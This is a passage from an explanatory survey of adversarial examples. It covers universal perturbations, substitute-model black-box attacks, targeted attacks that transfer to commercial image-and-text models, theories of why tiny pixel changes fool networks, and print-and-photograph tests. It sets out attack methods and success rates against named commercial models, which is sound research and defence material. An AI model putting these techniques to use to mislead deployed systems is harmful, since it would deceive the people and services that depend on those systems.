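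An attacker can do all the heavy computation beforehand. Altering a new photograph then takes one addition per pixel value and no further access to the network.

### Dominant labels and a test of retraining

The search doesn't specify which wrong label the network should give, but the wrong labels were very unevenly distributed. The group drew a diagram for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received after the change. The arrows converged on a few labels, which the group called dominant. The group suggests that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a shift in one direction moves many different photographs into the same region. The diagram doesn't test this hypothesis.

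The group tried to protect VGG-F, the network with the highest fooling rate under the L∞ limit, by showing it such patterns during training. They computed ten universal perturbations and trained the network for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each image with probability one half. They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network, which is a fairer test than reusing the old ones because a real attacker would also adapt.

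After retraining, the fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. Repeating the whole procedure on the retrained network raised the rate to 80.0%, and further rounds didn't bring it below 76.2%. The network also made slightly more errors on clean images. The test used only one network and a pool of ten patterns, so it doesn't rule out that more thorough training would do better.

Later researchers made universal perturbations easier to produce. In a 2020 survey, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues describe methods that train a second network to generate a range of patterns. Other methods need no photographs and look for a pattern that disturbs the outputs of the target network's inner layers. They also list universal perturbations for other tasks, including estimating depth in a picture, recognising speech and classifying text.

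### A substitute for a network the attacker can't see

The last column of the table is an example of transfer. The pattern computed on VGG-19 changed the answers of every other network on at least 53% of images, and Moosavi-Dezfooli's group concluded that adding it to a new image would probably fool an unknown network. The evidence for this is thin, because the pattern fooled GoogLeNet on little more than half the images, and all six networks were ImageNet classifiers. Someone attacking a company's private system may not know what data it was trained on or which labels it uses.

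*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) had addressed a harder case in February, in which a black-box attacker has no large collection of labelled images and sees only the label the target gives to each input. The attacker uses those labels to train a substitute network that imitates the target, then computes adversarial examples on the substitute with the fast gradient sign method.

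It is difficult to train a good enough substitute without asking the target for millions of labels. Substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn, so Papernot's group started with a small set of realistic inputs and trained a crude substitute on the target's labels for them. They then added a copy of each input, shifted slightly in the direction that changed the substitute's output fastest, asked the target to label the copies, and trained again. The set doubles in each round, so 100 inputs become 6,400 after six rounds. The extra inputs help the substitute learn where the target's answers change, which matters more for this purpose than getting every label right.

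Their main target was a network for reading handwritten digits, hosted by the company MetaMind. They uploaded 50,000 digits from the MNIST collection, and the service trained a network on them without revealing its design. The network read 94.97% of test digits correctly. One substitute started from 150 MNIST digits that the target had not trained on and reached 81.20% accuracy. Another started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad and reached 67.00%.

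The target misread 84.24% of the adversarial digits made on the first substitute, which is the error rate that Popular Science reported. It still misread 78.72% of those made on the second, although that substitute itself misread a third of ordinary digits. As the perturbation grew, most of the target's wrong answers became 4s and 8s, much as a few labels dominated GoogLeNet's wrong answers.

The researchers also attacked a network they had trained on their own machine to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. It misclassified 64.24% to 69.03% of the altered signs, depending on which of three substitutes was used to alter them. Signs altered using the least accurate substitute, which was 60.12% accurate, were misclassified about as often as those altered using the other two, or more often.

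Amazon and Google also offered services that trained models on a customer's data. On MNIST, both services produced models that were about 92% accurate. After 800 label requests, the attack made Amazon's model misclassify 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's 88.94%. The substitute here used logistic regression, a much simpler technique based on a weighted sum. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model used the same technique, which helps explain why its rate was higher than Google's. A more efficient way of choosing inputs raised the rate on Google's model to 97.72% with 2,000 requests.

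These results are weak evidence about the companies' own vision systems, because the researchers had each of these digit readers made to order. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in these tests was separate from Cloud Vision, the ready-made product that Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The perturbations were also large, with an epsilon of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 levels out of 255. Changes of that size would be very visible in most photographs.

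The attack can also work on models that aren't neural networks. *Transferability in Machine Learning*, published in May 2016 by some of the same researchers, found that adversarial examples transfer between models built with different techniques. An attacker could use either a neural network or logistic regression as a substitute for several older kinds of classifier, including decision trees, which have no gradient to exploit.

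An attacker who can get labels from a system may not need a substitute model. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built universal perturbations directly from the labels a target returns. At each step, their method adds a striped pattern to a set of images, then subtracts it, and keeps whichever version changes more labels. They tested the method on Microsoft's Azure service, among other systems, and argued that patterns made using a substitute often lose much of their effect on the target.

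### Why a chosen wrong label transfers less well

Tests on handwritten digits, which have only ten labels and little detail, left it unclear how well adversarial examples would transfer between large networks. In November 2016, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, using five ImageNet networks: three versions of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 images that all five networks labelled correctly, so that existing mistakes would not count as successful attacks.

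For untargeted attacks, researchers computed adversarial images on one network and tested them on the others. Depending on the pair of networks, the second still gave the right label for 5% to 39% of the images, so 61% to 95% of the attacks transferred. Attacks didn't always transfer better between networks of similar design. Images computed on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than images computed on the two larger ResNets did.

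Fooling other networks required a much larger change to an image than fooling the network used to create it. Liu's group could mislead the original network with a typical change of less than 2 levels per pixel value, but few of those images misled other networks. In the main tests the typical change was about 23 levels, well above the maximum of 16 that Kurakin's team allowed for any value. Random noise misled the networks far less often.

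Targeted attacks, by contrast, rarely carried over to other networks. The researchers picked a wrong label for each image, far in meaning from the right one. The network they used to compute the changes gave every image its target label. The other networks did so for at most 4% of the images, and allowing larger changes didn't raise that share.

To see why, Liu and colleagues took a picture of an anemone fish and changed its pixels along two directions, one given by VGG-16's gradient and the other random. They recorded the label each of five networks gave at every point on the resulting plane. The region with the correct label had a similar outline in all five. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of that region, so a change that does this on one network will often do it on another.

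A targeted attack has to reach the region where a network gives one particular wrong label, and the networks agreed much less about where those regions were. Near the picture, all three ResNets changed first to "orange" along the gradient, but further out even they gave different labels. Each network also used only 9 to 21 of its 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane, so a target label picked in advance would usually not appear there. The detailed map covers only one picture, but it fits the figures for all 100.

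If networks disagree about which images get a label, an attacker can look for an image that several of them label the same way. Liu's group averaged the probabilities of four networks, computed a targeted example for the average, and tested it on the fifth. The fifth network now gave the target label in 46% of cases when it was ResNet-50, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The typical change to these images was about 30 levels, so they were also noisier. For untargeted attacks, using four networks reduced the typical change to about 17 levels and fooled the fifth network more often, so that it labelled at most 6% of the images correctly.

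The group then sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service that used its own labels instead of ImageNet's. They didn't know its training data or design, and unlike Papernot's group, they collected no labels from the target service beforehand. Sharif and colleagues had tried to attack Face++, a commercial face recognition service, a month earlier.

Of the targeted examples computed on VGG-16 alone, Clarifai gave 57% labels unrelated to the picture and 2% labels close to the target. For examples computed on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. When a picture of a pug was altered so that the four networks would label it a sea lion, Clarifai's labels included "sea seal" and "ocean". The researchers judged the matches themselves, with 100 images in each group, so the percentages are approximate. Still, Clarifai uses a different set of labels from the networks, and it gave answers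 like these too often for chance to be a good explanation.

### Transfer to models that read images and text

Many commercial systems now give answers in ordinary language to questions about pictures. In most of these multimodal models, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model uses to write its answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their commercial models, but good encoders are freely available. One widely used family, CLIP, was trained to match pictures with their captions.

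A system that describes pictures has no fixed list of labels to target, so a targeted attack now starts from two pictures. The attacker alters the source picture until public encoders turn it into numbers similar to those for the target picture, then shows it to the commercial model and asks for a description. If the source shows a dog and the target a pizza, the attack works when the model describes a pizza.

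Early attacks on commercial models often failed. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the perturbations in failed attempts were spread almost evenly over the picture and had little recognisable structure. They either had no effect on the models or led them to describe the picture as "blurry" or "abstract". Li's group instead compared randomly chosen parts of the source with the target, using three versions of CLIP. This put details of the target into the perturbation, and success rates on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 rose above 90%.

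Jia, Qin and colleagues published the most recent results in October 2026, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They computed their examples on five public models, with an epsilon of 16, and used 1,000 pairs of pictures for each target. The commercial model described both the altered picture and the target picture. GPT-4o then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success.

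| Commercial model | Success rate of the targeted attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |

The team chose some of the attack's settings by trying them on six of these models, which may have raised the results for those six. The three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were not among the six, and when the team tested them in August 2026, the attack's average success rate was 66.7%. That is probably the better guide to how the attack would do on a model its designers hadn't tried.

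An attack's success rate depends on the attack as well as the model, so a low score for an old attack doesn't mean that a newer model is safe. When Jia and colleagues tested the first six models, the 2025 method from Li's group succeeded in 34.8% of cases on average, compared with 75.0% for their own method.

The evidence on whether models are becoming more robust is mixed. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested attacks that alter both a picture and its caption, and found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models. In Jia's tests, the GPT-5.6 models also resisted attacks better than their predecessors. Anthropic's models showed no such trend in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), where an attack succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

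These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. A threshold of 0.5 roughly means the two descriptions share a main subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also gives results for a threshold of 0.9, which requires a near match. At 0.9, its attack succeeded on 3.8% of pictures with GPT-5.4, 4.0% with Gemini 3 Flash and 12.1% with Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker can often make a model name the wrong main object, but rarely make it describe the whole target scene.

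Computing examples on several models still helps, as it did in 2016. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies attacks on AI agents that have to respect price limits. Examples computed on one of two public models succeeded against GPT-4o about 13% of the time, and examples computed on the other about 16%. Using both models together raised the rate to 41%, but adding two more raised it only to 45%. In the same paper, an attack that worked on 82% of images with a CLIP encoder worked on 39% to 52% with three other encoders. Transfer to commercial models may therefore depend partly on how closely their encoders resemble the public ones.

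Universal perturbations also work on closed-source multimodal models. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built single patterns that push any picture towards a chosen target, such as a cat. The 2016 patterns did not aim for a particular wrong label, and they worked best on the network used to compute them. On pictures not used to build the patterns, Lu's method beat the best earlier universal attack by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0.

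Most of these tests use a programming interface, but some altered pictures also work in the ordinary browser versions. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describing a panda as a dog, and a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The effect was weaker with an altered bird, for which the models mentioned metallic or scissor-like features. These are selected examples, so they show that such errors can happen in everyday use but not how often.

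## Why small changes alter the answer

Networks that label photographs accurately can change their answers when each pixel value moves by a level or two. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this a paradox because high accuracy suggests that the classes are well separated, but almost every image lies very close to one that the network puts in another class. A good explanation also has to account for why random noise of the same size rarely has any effect, why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, and why a single pattern can change the answer for most photographs. Researchers have offered explanations since 2013, but Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reported that there was still no consensus.

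### Rare errors close to every image

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the space of possible images. The pockets would be so rare that random sampling almost never finds one, but so widely scattered that nearly every image has one beside it. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers (those that can be written as fractions). Tanay and Griffin illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier would get a perfect test score. Yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

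Tests on handwritten digits by Szegedy and colleagues count against this idea, which attributes the pockets to the complicated, non-linear shape of a deep network's decision boundaries. If it were right, a model without hidden layers should be much harder to fool, because its boundaries are flat and leave no room for pockets. But making one such model misread every training digit took an average change of 0.062, on a scale from 0 to 1, while two networks with hidden layers needed 0.058 and 0.065.

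Transfer is also hard to explain if each pocket is an accident of one network's training. When digits were altered to fool one of those two networks, the other misread 20.3% of them, though it made no errors under stronger random noise. The idea also doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

Errors can be both rare and close to most images without lying in strange pockets. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial dataset with many dimensions. They proved that the average distance to the nearest error can't exceed a limit, which depends on the error rate and not on the model. The networks they trained came close to this limit. On that dataset, even a low error rate leaves errors near most points, and a network at the limit can increase the average distance only by making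 fewer errors. The proof doesn't cover photographs, whose structure is far more complicated.

### Too much straight-line behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Nearly linear parts make networks easier to train, but they also let tiny changes to many pixels add up. If this is right, changes calculated by treating a network as linear should fool the real network. The fast gradient sign method calculates changes this way, and they do fool real networks. On handwritten digits, with an epsilon of 0.25, the method made a network built from linear pieces misread 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The argument also explains why models without hidden layers are vulnerable.

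Tanay and Griffin agree that the effect of a perturbation on a weighted sum grows with the number of pixels, but they reject the conclusion that this explains why small changes alter the answer. The score that the perturbation has to overcome also grows, and the ratio between the two stays constant if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution.

To test whether extra pixels make a classifier easier to fool, researchers enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about 51 times as many. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misread 99% of the digits, the perturbation needed an L2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both equal a change of about 0.16 per pixel if spread evenly, so the extra pixels gave the attacker no advantage. But the enlarged digits contain hardly any new information, and a real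 high-resolution photograph might behave differently.

A second counterexample used images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and separated the classes perfectly. To change its answer for an image with a black right half, an attacker following the gradient has to lighten that half past mid-grey, which a person would also see as a move towards the other class. The model is linear and has 10,000 inputs but no adversarial examples, so linearity in many dimensions is not enough to cause them.

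The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a condition that explains both results. For a linear classifier with score w·x, small adversarial perturbations are possible if |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖, the overall size of the weights. In high dimensions this is likely if the weights point in a random direction, but in the black-and-white example they point straight from one class to the other, so the scores are too large for the condition to hold.

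### Boundaries that lie close to the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed an explanation based on the angle of the decision boundary. Natural photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. If they all lay on a flat sheet of paper, the boundary would be like a card cutting through it. Tilting the card about the line where it meets the paper would not change how it divides the paper. But a card tilted almost parallel to the paper is much closer to points on it than an upright card, so a small step off the paper can cross the card.

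Real data vary at least a little in every direction, so tilting the boundary affects accuracy slightly. In one example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the lower-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but it reduces the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was. Random noise still does little damage, because it rarely points towards the boundary.

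Little in training prevents such a tilt. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports another group's suggestion that training images stop influencing the boundary once the network classifies them correctly, which can leave the boundary close to those images. Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilting that improves accuracy from tilting that fits accidents of the training set. Regularisation, which penalises needlessly complicated solutions, should reduce the second kind. In their experiments with linear classifiers, strong regularisation weakened adversarial examples.

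This account is harder to apply to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that common forms of regularisation, such as dropout, didn't make them much less vulnerable, and the mathematics of tilting covers only linear classifiers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also notes that researchers have found adversarial examples inside the region of natural images, which is a difficulty for explanations that depend on leaving that region.

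### Directions shared by many images

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that, to change a network's answer, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest perturbation that would do so, where d is the number of values in the image. This holds for any network whose boundary is nearly flat, as well as for the weighted sum in the earlier example. They also showed that an attacker who can only combine m directions chosen at random needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the smallest possible. Restricting the attacker to 1% of the directions therefore makes the perturbation only ten times as large.

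The researchers checked this formula on 1,000 images for each of four networks, and the average results were within 10% of the prediction. Since the formula depends on nearly flat boundaries, this suggests that the boundaries around real images are nearly flat, which supports the straight-line approximation and counts against erratic pockets. The result doesn't explain why the boundary is so close to the image, because that distance is an input to the formula.

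Universal perturbations showed that the boundaries near different images also tend to face in similar directions. If those directions were unrelated, a universal pattern would have to be about as large as random noise that changes the label, which is about ten times the size of the patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found. For each of many images, they computed the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Each of these points straight at the nearest boundary, and a small number of directions accounted for most of them.

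The researchers then randomly mixed the 100 most important directions, out of roughly 150,000, and added the mixture to images they hadn't used to find those directions. A mixture of size 2,000 changed the label of nearly 38% of the images, compared with 10% for ordinary random noise. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports a fooling rate of 36% from five shared directions in one test but 1.7% in another, so images share directions to varying degrees.

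Shared directions explain why one pattern can fool a network on many images, but not why separately trained networks share them. The networks may share these directions because they are useful for the task. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes work by Jetley and colleagues, who found that networks get their accuracy from the same directions that make them vulnerable.

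### Patterns that predict the label but escape notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed this idea into a general account. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

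E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over images. The feature is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps a network classify images, but a small change to the image can make that feature misleading. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it does not favour a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

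Their mathematical model, which uses two bell-shaped clusters of data, shows how such a feature can dominate. If the measurements vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by the difference between the class averages divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a variance of 1, and another averages +0.01 or −0.01, with a variance of 0.0001. Both are equally reliable guides to the class, but the second gets 100 times the weight of the first. A typical image of the first class scores 1 × 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. Lowering the second measurement by 0.03 reduces the score to −1 and changes the label.

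The main experiment tested whether real networks can learn from such features alone. The researchers took a training image, say of a dog, and chose a target class, such as "cat". They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network labelled it a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". They did this for the whole training set, so almost all the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

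In one version, the researchers chose each image's target label at random. In the other, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so all the dogs might become "cats". The second version is a stricter test, because a network that learned what dogs look like from these images would call real dogs cats. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet.

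| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. The tiny perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes, which the new networks used to recognise unaltered images.

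A companion experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each image, the researchers started with an unrelated picture and changed it until the last hidden layer of a network trained to resist attacks responded to it as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these new images gave a network good accuracy both on normal images and under attack. When the researchers built the images using an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy on normal images but almost no resistance to attack. Resistance therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

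The account also predicts which networks will share adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

Other researchers tested these claims in a published discussion later in 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the perturbations might also carry small amounts of robust features, and estimated that this leakage could explain some of the accuracy in the version with random targets. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the version with fixed wrong labels guards against this, since its visible features point to the wrong class. The 43.7% accuracy from that version is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3% from the version with random targets.

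Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one through its labels. The original team answered that the effect also appears between networks of different designs, which can't copy each other's weights. They said that if the copying works through shared features, that is what they had hypothesised.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. He constructed adversarial examples that exploit faults in a particular network and don't transfer to others. A new network trained on them learns nothing that helps with ordinary images. This also counts against the copying objection, because if the new network were only copying the old one through its labels, these examples should have worked equally well. The original paper allows for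 such examples, since it claimed only that non-robust features are one cause.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are, because the experiments extracted them from networks trained on labels. The mislabelled images show that such networks can use the features, but they might be of little use to a network trained in another way.

### Whether people respond to the same patterns

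If the patterns are real properties of photographs, people might respond to them weakly without noticing. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool several networks at once. They showed each picture to people for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. They made fewer mistakes when the same perturbation was turned upside down, so a general loss of image quality doesn't explain the result. The perturbations affected people far less than they affected the networks, and the experiment doesn't show that people would make these mistakes if they had time to look. Some perturbations also changed edges and textures in ways a person could recognise.

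In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels. But this was a slight bias across many forced choices, and people free to name the object would still name it correctly. People and networks may therefore differ partly in degree, though the difference is very large.

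### How the explanations fit together

Researchers have recently looked for a cause in how networks store information. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition, so the features have to share dimensions. For example, if three features lie at 120 degrees to one another in two dimensions, raising one by 1 lowers each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can use this interference to change one feature by changing others.

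Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that superposition alone was enough to make networks vulnerable in artificial settings where they controlled it precisely. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In small artificial models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that training for robustness changed superposition. For ResNet18, a real image network, they report only that training for robustness changed superposition, so it remains unclear whether superposition causes the vulnerability there or training reduces both independently.

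*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes that the set of images a network assigns to one class extends in far too many directions, so that it passes close to images of everything else. On this view, a lasting solution would have to reduce the number of directions.

Most of these explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. Nearly flat boundaries explain why a simple gradient calculation works and random noise doesn't. Useful but fragile patterns explain why the boundaries lie so close to the images and why separate networks share them. In the model by Ilyas and colleagues, these patterns lie in the low-variance directions along which Tanay and Griffin's boundaries tilt. Tilting that improves accuracy corresponds to non-robust features, while tilting that only fits chance patterns in the training set resembles Nakkiran's bugs.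 Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as an addition to the older explanations. The original idea of pockets fits least well because it relies on highly irregular boundaries, and the measurements found nearly flat ones.

None of these causes explains everything on its own. The black-and-white images rule out linearity as the only cause, and Nakkiran's examples rule out useful features as the only cause. Theoretical work also supports this. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that networks with random weights have adversarial examples, even though they have learned nothing from any photograph.

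## Printed images photographed by a phone

Printing a picture and photographing the print changes its pixel values in ways an attacker doesn't control. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues used an office printer and a phone to test how many adversarial images still fooled a classifier after these changes.

### The experiment

The researchers arranged pairs of images on a page, each a clean image and its altered version, and put a QR code in each corner. They printed the pages at 600 dots per inch on a Ricoh MP C5503 and photographed them by hand with a Nexus 5x. A program then located the four codes, used them to correct the perspective, and cut out each image as a square of its original size. If the program missed a code, it discarded the whole photograph. This usually removed 3% to 6% of the images, and never more than 10%. The researchers then ran the remaining squares through Inception v3,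 the network they had used to compute the alterations.

The researchers chose not to control the light, angle or distance carefully, because variation in them could break a pattern that relies on exact pixel values. They didn't look for difficult conditions either, and took every photograph in normal indoor light with the phone pointing roughly straight at the page.

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" reports tests of the fast, basic iterative and least-likely-class methods at epsilons of 2, 4, 8 and 16, using two sets of 102 images for each combination. The first set is a random sample, used to estimate how often an attack would succeed on an arbitrary picture. The second set represents an attacker who can choose the picture. For this set, the network labelled every clean image correctly. It gave every altered file a wrong label, to which it assigned a probability of at least 80%,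 and the right label was not among its first five choices. An attacker who has the weights can check all this before printing anything.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many attacks the camera undid, since the network also mislabels some clean photographs. Kurakin and colleagues therefore defined the destruction rate, d:

d = Σ C(Xₖ) · [1 − C(X′ₖ)] · C(T(X′ₖ)) / Σ C(Xₖ) · [1 − C(X′ₖ)]

Xₖ is a clean image, X′ₖ is its altered version and T is the transformation, in this case printing, photographing and cropping. C is 1 if the network gives the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. The lower sum counts the images on which the attack worked in digital form. The upper sum counts those that the network labels correctly again after the transformation.

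Suppose the network labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 50 of those 80. If the network labels 10 of those 50 correctly once they are photographed, the destruction rate is 10/50, or 20%. The 20 images the network got wrong from the start don't count.

The table gives top-1 results for two of the four epsilons. The first three columns of figures show accuracy on the randomly chosen images.

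| Method and ε | Clean, photographed | Altered, digital file | Altered, photographed | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Fast, 4 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative, 4 | 63.7% | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
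| Least likely class, 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least likely class, 4 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% | 91.9% |

With the fast method at an epsilon of 16, accuracy on the altered images was almost the same before and after they were photographed. Photographing them undid about one successful attack in eight (a destruction rate of 12.5%), so a similar number of other images must have been mislabelled only after being photographed.

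With about 100 images in each set, sampling error can move a percentage by around ten points either way. Accuracy on the clean photographs ranged from 63.7% to 79.8% across the random sets. The fast method's 43-point gap between clean and altered photographs is far too large to be chance. For the least-likely-class method at an epsilon of 4, the gap was one point, so the photographed attack had no measurable effect.

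### Why the strongest digital attack survived worst

Of the three methods, the least-likely-class method reduced accuracy the most on digital files but the least on photographs. At an epsilon of 16, accuracy on its images rose from 1.0% to 60.0% after they were printed and photographed, not far below the 71.1% for photographs of clean images.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the iterative methods' finer adjustments, whose effect depends on the combination of many pixel values. These adjustments work very well on the file they were computed for, but the camera doesn't reproduce that file exactly.

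The results for preselected images support this explanation. Choosing images that the attack had already made the network misclassify with high confidence helped the fast method, but it made images from both iterative methods less likely to survive being photographed. For the basic iterative method at an epsilon of 16, the destruction rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. The researchers suggest that the iterative methods often reach high confidence through adjustments that a photograph destroys.

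To see which parts of printing and photographing undo the attacks, the researchers used a computer to apply simpler transformations to 1,000 attack images made with an epsilon of 16. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the attacks made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and less than 20% of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid many more, reaching 80% to 90% for the iterative methods. None of the transformations undid every attack.

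These results make sense if the attack depends on the fine detail of its pattern. Brightening a picture adds the same amount to every pixel value, which leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so if the attacker has raised one value by 16 and lowered the next by 16, the changes cancel out.

Vice described the noise as "specifically engineered" in one place and as "random data" in another, but only the first description is right. The clean images went through the same printer and phone as the altered ones and picked up the same ordinary flaws, yet in the fast-method test at an epsilon of 16, accuracy on them fell only from 85.3% to 79.8%. Random noise can even help the network recognise altered images, because it sometimes breaks the computed pattern and restores the right label.

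### What the phone test left open

The researchers did not design their perturbations to survive the camera, so an attacker who did could expect a higher success rate. Other test conditions made the attack easier. The prints were flat, the phone faced them almost directly, and the program used QR codes to find exactly where to crop. A camera in a car has to find a sign without such markers, from changing distances and angles.

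The researchers also measured the attack only on the network whose weights they had. To test it on another model, they showed several prints to an open-source TensorFlow demonstration app, which classifies images from the phone's camera. The app recognised a clean print of a washing machine but mislabelled altered versions. They repeated the demonstration live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking contest, but did not report a success rate.

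A year later, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that movement would defeat such attacks. They reasoned that a perturbation might work from one distance or angle but not from the rest. A car approaching a stop sign takes many pictures of it, so the control system could go by the majority.

They tested this on YOLO, an object detector. Unlike a classifier, which labels a whole picture, a detector finds the objects in a scene and draws a box around each. They took 180 photographs of stop signs, mostly used the first 100 to attack the detector, and kept the last 30 for attacks on a separate traffic-sign classifier. They then printed cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few metres away. Their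 perturbations were very large, with an epsilon of 51 for the fast method.

| Attack | Distance | Clean prints recognised | Altered prints recognised | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, against the detector | 0.5 m | 65% | 29% | 32% |
| Iterative, against the detector | 1.5 m | 28% | 27% | 86% |
| Fast, against the classifier | 0.5 m | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Fast, against the classifier | 1.5 m | 30% | 7% | 22% |

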